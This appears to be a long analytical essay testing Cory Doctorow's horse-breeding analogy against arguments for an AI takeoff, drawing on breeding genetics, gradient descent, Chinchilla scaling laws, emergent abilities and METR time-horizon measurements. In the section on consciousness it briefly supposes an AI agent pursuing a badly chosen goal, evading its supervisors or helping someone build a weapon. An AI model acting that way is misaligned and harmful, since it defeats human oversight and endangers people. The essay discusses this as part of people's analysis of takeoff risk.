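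*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes both Dreyfus brothers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wanted to explain why AI has repeatedly gone through great optimism followed by disappointment. She blamed four mistakes, and the first was the first-step fallacy, in which people see a machine do something amazing in one narrow area and assume that the whole field has moved much closer to general AI. People called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step, then IBM's quiz-playing Watson, then OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum of progress was common sense, and Mitchell thought that problem was still unsolved.

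But she drew a weaker conclusion than Doctorow. She wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more training data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Her caution is justified, because showing that an inference is bad doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Stuart Dreyfus's joke works because everybody knows how high trees are. Nobody knew how far the perceptron, a simple neural network that the US Navy demonstrated in 1958, could lead. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it eventually to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and within a few years funding for AI research had dried up. By then the perceptron looked like a dead end, as the monkey's climb is in Dreyfus's joke.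 Yet Mitchell calls it a precursor of today's deep neural networks, which began to recognise speech and translate languages once researchers had huge datasets, fast chips and better training methods.

The perceptron was a first step towards machines that talk and write, although nobody in 1958 had good grounds for saying so. The critics were also right, because the later steps needed new inventions. One reader commented under Doctorow's November 2020 column that "the first step is indeed machine learning". That may also turn out to be true, but the reader had no better grounds for saying so than the Navy had.

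### The analogy as an argument

Doctorow has never set his reasoning out in steps. Put together from the columns, the blog and the book, it goes roughly like this:

1. Today's AI systems work by statistical inference.
2. Continuous improvement of a method gives better results of the same kind, as breeding gives better horses.
3. General intelligence requires comprehension, and statistical inference is a different kind of thing from comprehension, however accurate it becomes.
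4. Improving today's systems will therefore not produce general intelligence.
5. General intelligence, if it is possible, needs a separate breakthrough.
6. A superintelligence would have to be generally intelligent.
7. More chips and more training data will therefore not turn language models into a superintelligence.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows. Horse breeding illustrates the second step but can't prove it, because one case of improvement that stayed within its kind doesn't show that all improvement does. The example is also relevant only if training a neural network is similar enough to breeding.

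The third step relies on definitions. Doctorow admitted in 2020 that there is no agreement on what "intelligence" means, but said that all the leading definitions include comprehension. A definition might determine what we call a machine, but it can't determine what the machine will be able to do, which is what concerns people who worry about a takeoff.

The conclusion also applies only to scaling in the narrow sense, without changing the method. Ruling out a takeoff altogether would require another premise, either that nobody will find the breakthrough in time or that AI systems short of general intelligence can't help find it.

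The seven steps contain four claims that people can accept or reject separately. Someone can accept much of each claim and still expect a fast takeoff.

| Claim | What someone who expects a takeoff can accept | What they have to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are the wrong kind of thing | They are not minds | Nothing built from them can do AI research |
| Improving one method hits a ceiling | Every method has a ceiling | The ceiling is too low for useful AI research |
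| The missing part needs a separate invention | Something is missing | Only people can invent it, at the usual pace |
| Prediction never becomes understanding or consciousness | No language model will ever be conscious | No language model can do work for which people need understanding |

Some evidence supports the claim about a ceiling. Around GPT-4.5, pre-training alone stopped being worth the expense, and the laboratories turned to training models to reason. Doctorow could fairly compare this to smiths giving up the hammer. His opponents could reply that the same companies found the new process and applied it to the kind of networks they already had, without anything like the long delay between blacksmithing and machining. Both descriptions are accurate. A takeoff depends on how capable each method can make models before it needs replacing, and neither the blacksmith analogy nor the horse-breeding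 analogy helps to estimate that.

The need for a separate invention is the easiest part of the analogy to accept, because many takeoff arguments already include it. In Good's intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which requires new designs and not only bigger copies of the old one. Sutskever is also counting on new research to reach superintelligence. Even in the blacksmith's world, somebody had to make the first lathe without a lathe. The remaining dispute is whether language models can do a useful share of the inventing. Doctorow's 2020 columns don't discuss that question, which was barely being debated when they appeared.

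The argument can be made without any claim about consciousness. Doctorow himself gives the best example in the April 2026 post, where he calls limited liability companies artificial lifeforms that have escaped their makers' control and now endanger the human species. A reader can find this alarming without believing that companies are conscious.

"Understanding" is harder to deal with because people use the word for both an inner experience and an ability. Doctorow treats it as an ability when he writes that a program without understanding can't know when it is wrong. Developers can test this prediction by checking whether models find and correct their own errors. If a system could do everything that a person who understands can do, but still didn't "really" understand, the missing quality would not affect a takeoff.

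Mitchell repeats advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976, McDermott complained that researchers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" are assuming what they ought to prove. He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something. People who call a language model "autocomplete" or a "word-guessing app" should try the same exercise, since they are also assuming an answer.

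### Minds or library catalogues

"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (*Science*, 2025), by the academics Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, gives the most developed version of the claim that language models are the wrong kind of thing. Shalizi, a statistician, reprints the abstract and expands on it in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), on his blog Three-Toed Sloth.

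The four use "cultural technology" to mean one that changes how ideas pass from person to person, as writing, printing and sound recording did. They call the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and propose that people view large models primarily as a new way of using information that other humans have accumulated. On this view, when someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, the model puts the applicant in touch with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier letters. Shalizi compares this to the card catalogues in which library users once looked up other people's books.

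Shalizi thinks a language model's reply is a sample from the text likely to follow the prompt. In his account, the model treats prompts that look different as similar, with similar continuations, so it can sensibly answer questions that aren't in its training data. Telling it to act as an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that follows a description of an agent. He concludes that these systems have no beliefs or desires, don't reason or plan, and lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. He takes sole responsibility for this blunter version.

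This account has an advantage over the horse-breeding analogy because it describes what language models are, while Doctorow mostly describes what they won't become. It also depends less on how the models are built. Shalizi suspects that neural networks may just be the first thing people tried that worked, and says his argument would apply equally to other ways of learning the patterns in text.

It does depend on how developers train the model. Pre-training fits a model to reproduce a body of text, but reinforcement learning with automatic checks can also reward solutions that nobody has written down. Shalizi counts the workers who rate a model's answers among the people it connects to the user, which seems reasonable, but a program that checks proofs doesn't pass on anybody's culture. Williams reported that this November Anthropic's Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,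 which no library held. Shalizi could answer that libraries held the ideas behind the proof, and that a mathematician worked on it with the model. But a model that helps combine existing ideas into major new theorems already does much of what a takeoff would require.

The word "primarily" in the abstract also allows for other views of these systems, which Shalizi's own version rules out. One researcher could sensibly treat chatbots as a successor to print when studying their effects on schools or newspapers, while another measures how much they speed up AI research. A technology can speed up research without having beliefs, as printing did a great deal for science. Only the stronger claim, that these systems cannot reason or plan, counts against a takeoff, and only if it means they will fail at tasks for which people need reasoning and planning.

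Ted Underwood, a literary scholar who also writes about AI as a cultural technology, doubts the talk of superintelligence even if the models are capable, because he argues that institutions depend on disagreement between independent parties. If somebody automated the panels that review grant applications for the US National Science Foundation, the system would develop blind spots and eventually need outside criticism. Another AI might provide it, but somebody else would have to build or control that AI. This is a good objection to the idea of one supremely intelligent system that runs everything. It is weaker inside an AI laboratory, where an experiment can often show that a new training method has failed, whoever proposed it.

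## Is training a language model like breeding horses?

Breeding and training both improve something in small steps towards a measurable goal, so the comparison is natural. It is also fairly easy to check, because biologists have good data on racehorses and both processes follow simple equations.

### How breeding works, and why it slows down

Animal breeders predict their progress with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S is the selection differential, or how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. R is the response, or how far their offspring exceed that average. The heritability, h², is the proportion of the variation between animals that comes from genes whose effects add up, so that parents pass those effects on reliably.

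Suppose the heritability of speed is 0.3 and a breeder mates horses that run 1 metre per second faster than average. Their foals will be about 0.3 metres per second faster than average. The parents' other 0.7 came from things like good feeding, good training and luck, which foals don't inherit.

Heritability is lower in real racehorses. Sharman and Wilson (2023), in *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, analysed 692,534 race times from 76,960 horses in Great Britain. They estimated a heritability of 0.124 for sprints, 0.122 for middle distances and 0.074 for long distances, so the foals in the example would gain only about 0.12 metres per second in a sprint. When they left the trainer out of the sprint calculation, the estimate rose to 0.244. Well-bred horses tend to go to better trainers, so if the trainer is left out, some of the trainer's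 effect is counted as genetic.

The equation also shows why gains run out. Selection can only use differences that already exist in the herd. As the best version of each gene spreads to every horse, the heritable differences shrink, so h² and R fall towards zero, however strict the breeder is. New mutations replace the lost variation very slowly. Breeding for speed may also weaken other traits a horse needs, such as strong legs.

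Mark Denny, a biologist at Stanford, thought thoroughbreds had nearly reached their top speed. In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), he fitted statistical models to race records and found that each species has a maximum speed, and that current records are close to it. According to Live Science's *Kentucky Derby Horses More Fragile, But Not Faster*, he found that winning times levelled off in 1949 in the Kentucky Derby, 1971 in the Preakness Stakes and 1973 in the Belmont Stakes.

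Those are three famous races over middle and long distances. *Racehorses are getting faster* (Sharman and Wilson, 2015) used 616,084 British race times, including sprints, and adjusted for conditions such as soft ground. The table combines its results with the genetic estimates from 2023.

| Distance | Speed of elite winners, 1850 to 2012 | Elite winners, yearly change since 1997 | All runners, yearly change since 1997 | Part of that yearly change due to genes |
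|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint (6 furlongs, 1.2 km) | +12.9% | +0.110% | +0.090% | 0.05% |
| Middle (10 furlongs, 2 km) | +10.6% | +0.020% | +0.065% | 0.04% |
| Long (17 furlongs, 3.4 km) | +9.7% | −0.009% | +0.034% | 0.006% |

Sprinters are still improving. The predicted winning time in an elite six-furlong race fell from 72.92 seconds in 1997 to 71.74 in 2012, a difference of more than seven horse lengths in a race that horses usually win by little more than one. But not all of the improvement in the table comes from breeding. Speeds rose quickly between the late 1800s and 1910, for example, when jockeys were adopting a new way of riding.

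The levelling-off at long distances may not be a biological ceiling either. Sharman and Wilson used the genetic gains to estimate how selective breeders had been. For long-distance speed, the gains were equivalent to breeding from more than 80% of the horses, which is very weak selection. Breeders also want a pedigree that sells, and their choice of mates is limited because thoroughbred rules forbid artificial insemination and a leading stallion can cost over £100,000 per mating.

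Racehorses are therefore a weaker example of a hard limit than people tend to assume, but a good example of slow progress. At 0.05% a year, genetic improvement would take almost 1,400 years to double a sprinter's speed to more than 70 miles an hour.

### How training works

Training changes a network's parameters instead of an animal's genes. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, give the simplest form of the rule:

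dxᵢ/dt = −α ∂U/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is one parameter, t is the progress of training and U is the loss. The term ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope, or how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, with a parameter of 0.50, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the parameter by 0.02 to 0.48, and the loss falls by about 0.04. The computer does this for every parameter at once.

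Each setting of the parameters is a different program. Training searches through these programs by repeatedly adjusting the current parameters in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error.

Training by gradient descent is mathematically closer to breeding than it looks. Whitelam and colleagues studied a network that changes by random mutation. The computer adds a small random number to every parameter, keeps the change if the loss falls, and usually undoes it if the loss rises. They proved that as the mutations get smaller, the average path over many runs approaches the path of gradient descent. Their scheme resembles breeding with one parent and no mating, and they note that more complicated kinds of artificial evolution do not reduce to gradient descent as neatly.

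Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection and most learning algorithms into a single formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Δθ is the change in a herd's average traits or in a network's parameters. The force, f, measures how steeply performance improves with each trait or parameter, and the matrix M sets how far each can move in response. The other terms cover influences such as momentum (b) and random noise (ξ). In breeding, M is the variation within the herd. Where the animals don't differ, M is zero and selection has no effect. Selection can't give horses wheels, for example, because no herd has ever varied in its number of wheels. In plain gradient descent, M is the same for every parameter, so any parameter with a nonzero slope can move.

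Frank presents the formula as a way of dividing change into parts, not as a hypothesis about the world. The formula supports Doctorow's instinct that breeding and training are related, but it can't predict how far either will go.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In the month of Doctorow's first column, Carter (2020) objected to the analogy in a blog post, *AI and Human Workers*, arguing that an organic process naturally doesn't turn into a machine, whereas one kind of machine intelligence might well develop into a higher kind. A reader made a similar point under Doctorow's November column, writing that "we're breeding machine intelligence". Both objections assume that today's programs already have a lower form of the same intelligence, which Doctorow denies. It is more useful to look for differences between training a language model and breeding horses.

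Training can produce a wider range of things than breeding can. Mathematicians have proved that a neural network with enough units can represent any smooth function, whereas a horse breeder has only the variation that horses happen to carry. Every intermediate animal also has to be born, survive and reproduce. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that freely rotating wheels are very efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to store energy. Larger wheels hardly ever evolve because so few of the intermediate forms are useful. A half-trained network doesn't have to be useful, as long as the next training step reduces its loss.

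Another difference is that breeders select for a few traits at most, while pre-training scores a network on how well it predicts text of every kind, including the next line of a proof, the next move in a recorded chess game and the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. These are hard to predict well from word associations alone. However, the loss is an average over all the text, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a network can reduce its loss quite a lot by getting better at commas and stock phrases while barely improving on proofs.

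Engineers can also change the method midway. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* traces today's models through a series of inventions going back to the neural networks of the 1950s, and argues that if scaling stalls, laboratories will try existing alternatives until one works. It estimates how long this would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives the next advance of that size an even chance of arriving within nine years and a one-in-four chance of arriving within three. A single interval is thin evidence for these odds, and they depend on which inventions are counted. Anyone who relies on a change of method also concedes the narrow version of Doctorow's claim, because switching methods is like a horse breeder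 giving up breeding for machining.

The most important difference for a takeoff is that a language model can help make its successor. A model that can program can work on the software that trains the next model, while a fast horse contributes only its genes to the next generation. Horse breeding has never had such a feedback loop, so the racehorse data can't show whether one would accelerate or die out.

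Consciousness, which Doctorow often brings into the argument, is mostly a distraction. A virus isn't conscious, but it can kill millions of people. An AI agent could pursue a badly chosen goal, evade its supervisors or help somebody build a weapon without having any inner experience. In Doctorow's own example, a locomotive can pull far more than a horse without being conscious. Doctorow also claims that statistical inference can't produce comprehension. If comprehension means an ability, that claim would count against a takeoff.

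### What a defender of the analogy can reply

There is still a good case for the analogy despite all these differences. Gradient descent is a local search, since each step depends only on the slope at the network's current position. Like breeding, it improves the traits that people score, and any others that appear are by-products. Some setting of the parameters would be a general intelligence, but training won't necessarily find it.

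A small experiment supports this last point. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures "the way one might breed dogs or horses". Each picture came from a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Users chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site generated the next 15 by mutation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

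The researchers then took a network with the same structure, gave it random parameters and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks draw pictures that look identical but work very differently inside. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and both halves of the face rely on the same parts of the network. Changing one parameter can alter the height of the mouth, and changing another can make the skull wink. The trained network keeps the two halves separate until the final layer, and changing its parameters only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places with small variations.

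A technical detail further supports the defence. The researchers had to rearrange the bred network into regular layers before training could copy the skull at all. With the original structure, gradient descent failed to find parameters that draw the skull, even though the bred network showed that they exist.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. It apparently had no general method of adding.

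This is suggestive, but a network that draws one picture is far simpler than a language model trained on most of the internet. The researchers also acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, although the internal disorder could persist. They expect it to do the most harm at the edge of human knowledge, where models have few examples to learn from. Even if they are right, the disorder might only make models slower to learn and less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

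The experiment is also slightly awkward for Doctorow, because breeding produced the better network, though Kumar and colleagues don't conclude that breeding is the superior method. They think it may have helped that Picbreeder's users had no fixed goal. A user who was breeding an image of an egg and got something like a teapot could switch to teapots. Horse breeders who want to win races don't have that freedom, and neither does an algorithm that minimises a loss.

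### Selection did produce locomotives, eventually

Evolution provides the most direct reply to the analogy. Natural selection works like breeding, except that survival and reproduction replace the breeder's choices. It has no foresight, yet it produced human brains, and humans built locomotives. Small hereditary improvements can therefore lead to something of a completely different kind, which refutes the general principle that improving a method only ever gives more of the same.

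That doesn't mean training will do the same. Evolution had far more time than any breeder. The British racing data from 1850 to 2012 cover about 17 generations of horses, while a few hundred thousand generations separate people from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. Evolution was also very slow. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, and has only a 6% chance of doing so. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter at every step, so training might need much less time. But nobody knows how many training steps equal one generation, so we can't use the comparison to predict a date.

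The environment was different too. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid injury and deal with other people who were also becoming cleverer. A network in pre-training learns from a fixed record of what people wrote. That record contains the results of much human thinking, so it might be a shortcut to general intelligence, but it might also leave out whatever forced brains to become general. Reinforcement learning and work as an agent give models some experience of the consequences of their actions, though mostly in software.

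A large-scale search doesn't guarantee general intelligence either. Natural selection has acted on the ancestors of horses for as long as on ours, across a whole planet, without producing general intelligence in horses. Evolution shows that a local search can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

Even this one success may have been harder than it looks. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders how likely it was will still live on a planet where it did. Yudkowsky discusses work on this problem by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, and gives an example with lockpickers. Suppose many people each try to open five locks within five hours, and every lock takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent roughly equal time on each lock, even if one is normally ten times harder than another, so they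 can't tell from experience which lock was the hard one. By the same reasoning, the steps that led to mice could have been extraordinarily unlikely. The last few million years of human evolution are probably too short to contain such a step.

### Testing the arguments for takeoff in the same way

Yudkowsky draws a much more ambitious conclusion from evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Blind selection found these algorithms without each improvement taking ten times as long as the last. He also points out that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk to save energy as their algorithms improved, but they grew. Yudkowsky infers that intelligence was not becoming much harder to improve, and that minds able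 to improve themselves would therefore take off.

The evidence for the shape of this curve is thin, because fossils don't directly show how intelligent our ancestors were. Yudkowsky admits that he is arguing loosely when he says that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. He also accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns. He answers that mutations with very small benefits rarely spread, so each improvement must still have brought a worthwhile benefit. But that benefit only had to be reproductive. If people preferred the cleverest partner available, being slightly cleverer than a rival could bring many more children without much more ability to solve problems.

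Some of the hominid gains may also have been possible only once. Inventing nuclear weapons took the knowledge of many people, who could pass it on through speech and writing. Chimpanzees can't do this, which may explain much of the gap between the two species. Language models already start with a large share of humanity's written knowledge. Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed thresholds of this kind but finds it implausible that none remain, since people can't copy their minds onto new hardware or rewrite their own code. His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rest on evidence from hominids.

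The larger problem is that natural selection improved hominid brains from outside, whereas he expects AI to redesign itself. The fossil record could at most show that intelligence is not too hard to improve. Like the horse-breeding analogy, it can't show whether self-improvement would run away.

Yudkowsky roughly agrees with Doctorow on one narrow point, that size alone is not enough. He reasons that if enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He also calls it "entirely pointless" to predict the arrival of AI just by extrapolating computing power.

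People who expect rapid change also use a horse analogy, in which steadily improving engines suddenly became able to replace horses. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) reproduces a short argument that steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, and that for the first 120 of those years this had no noticeable effect on horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

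The arithmetic is correct, since 20% a decade compounds to a 38-fold improvement over two centuries, and a steady trend can cross an important threshold without warning. But the machines that replaced American horses were mostly cars, lorries and tractors with internal combustion engines, so the story includes the change of method that Doctorow says is necessary. The replacement also took twenty years, and the engines did not help design later engines.

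## Can steady scaling produce a sudden jump in ability?

Scaling lowers a model's prediction error smoothly, and by surprisingly little at each step. But people care whether a model can do a particular job, and its ability to do that job can change much more abruptly.

### What ten times the compute buys

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses:

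L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

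DeepMind's published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants made the fit worse. The table uses both the published and the corrected constants to calculate the loss of Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its name. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute is enough for about 3.2 times as many of each.

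| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.854 | 1.921 |
| Reduction | 3.5% | 2.7% |

In the corrected version, Chinchilla's loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. The gain is small, but even a perfect predictor would only reach 16.2%. Ten times the compute removes a third of the error that scaling can remove.

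Nobody knows the limit, E, very precisely. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller training runs in the same data and got 1.91 for E. The three estimates of E differ by about four times the drop in loss from a tenfold increase in compute. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), researchers still widely use DeepMind's fitting method.

In practice, the law mainly changed how developers divided their budgets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that earlier advice had favoured very large models because it relied on measurements from early in training. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

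Chinchilla also shows that loss and ability are only loosely connected. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Its loss was only about 1% lower by the corrected formula. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues reported that it scored 65.1% on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. On an exam covering 57 subjects, it did better than Gopher in 51 and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, and nobody could have predicted from the loss alone which subjects those would be.

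### Scaling practice and thinking time

Prediction error says little about reinforcement learning. Researchers instead measure how a model's success rate on the practice problems changes with compute.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how reinforcement learning scales. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as computing power increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. They could predict fairly well from the early part of a run how a much longer one would end. These results give reason to doubt that one method can bring unlimited gains, but they also show that engineers can raise a ceiling without inventing a new kind of AI.

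Accuracy also rises with the compute a model uses to answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it published charts of accuracy on competition mathematics against the compute used for training and for answering. Toby Ord compared the charts' slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and estimated that going from about 20% to 80% accuracy took 100 times as much compute for answering, or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

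Companies could afford such multiples at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their training budgets. Once it takes up a large share, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier rather than to more research effort, and that kind of boost may not repeat.

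### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models were scaled up. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so the smaller models' results can't be extrapolated to predict it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, and accuracy rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters.

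Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how answers were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer that earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement in skill can therefore produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

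This explains many of the jumps well, but it doesn't make them harmless. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the right one. The critique mostly gives reason to hope that people can predict a jump if they measure the underlying skill.

Later work found that scoring methods don't fully explain these jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training a small model directly on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used this to predict emergence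 in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This gives developers useful but limited warning, since they often increase compute by more than that between generations.

### Small errors and long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to agents, which must get many steps right in a row. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes a 30-step task about 4% of the time.

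| Success rate per step | Success on a 30-step task | Steps in a task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 7 |
| 99% | 74% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

A seemingly modest improvement on a test of single steps, from 90% to 99%, turns a useless agent into one that somebody might pay for. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets an agent manage tasks about ten times longer. If the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, the length of task the agent can manage grows exponentially.

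Real agents differ from this model in two ways. They can notice a failed step and try again, which helps a great deal in programming, where the code either runs or doesn't. Their failures are also less random. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its mistakes were random slips, it would have succeeded on nearly every task some of the time. It apparently lacked something that the tasks in the failed third required, so making fewer slips would not have been enough to complete them.

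### Measuring ability in hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

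GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That is more than 14 doublings in seven years, or one about every six months. METR's January update (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record but 130.8 days for models since 2023.

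Progress accelerated, but fairly gently. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought greatly scaled-up reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached two hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

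Forecasters have also been too cautious. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She doesn't take the model's 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take almost sixteen months.

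The test was running out of hard tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January version and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's attempt to extend its measurements. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

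The new tests include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks where a program can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, models have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

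### Disputes over the time horizons

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the two-to-30-minute range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons in those years may reflect how they are measured more than improvement in the models.

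The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also argues that the published figures are too low. But ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single horizon. This may not hold if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

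The most serious dispute is over whether these results hold for ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria, and METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such figures with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He extended METR's trend with a broader index of benchmark scores and estimated that the best models in September should complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's data on real research work implied a task length of only about 12 minutes at that success rate, and Google's implied about nine. The gap shrank when Naam compared the same models, but the benchmark-based figures were still 33 times higher than OpenAI's and 41 times higher than Google's.

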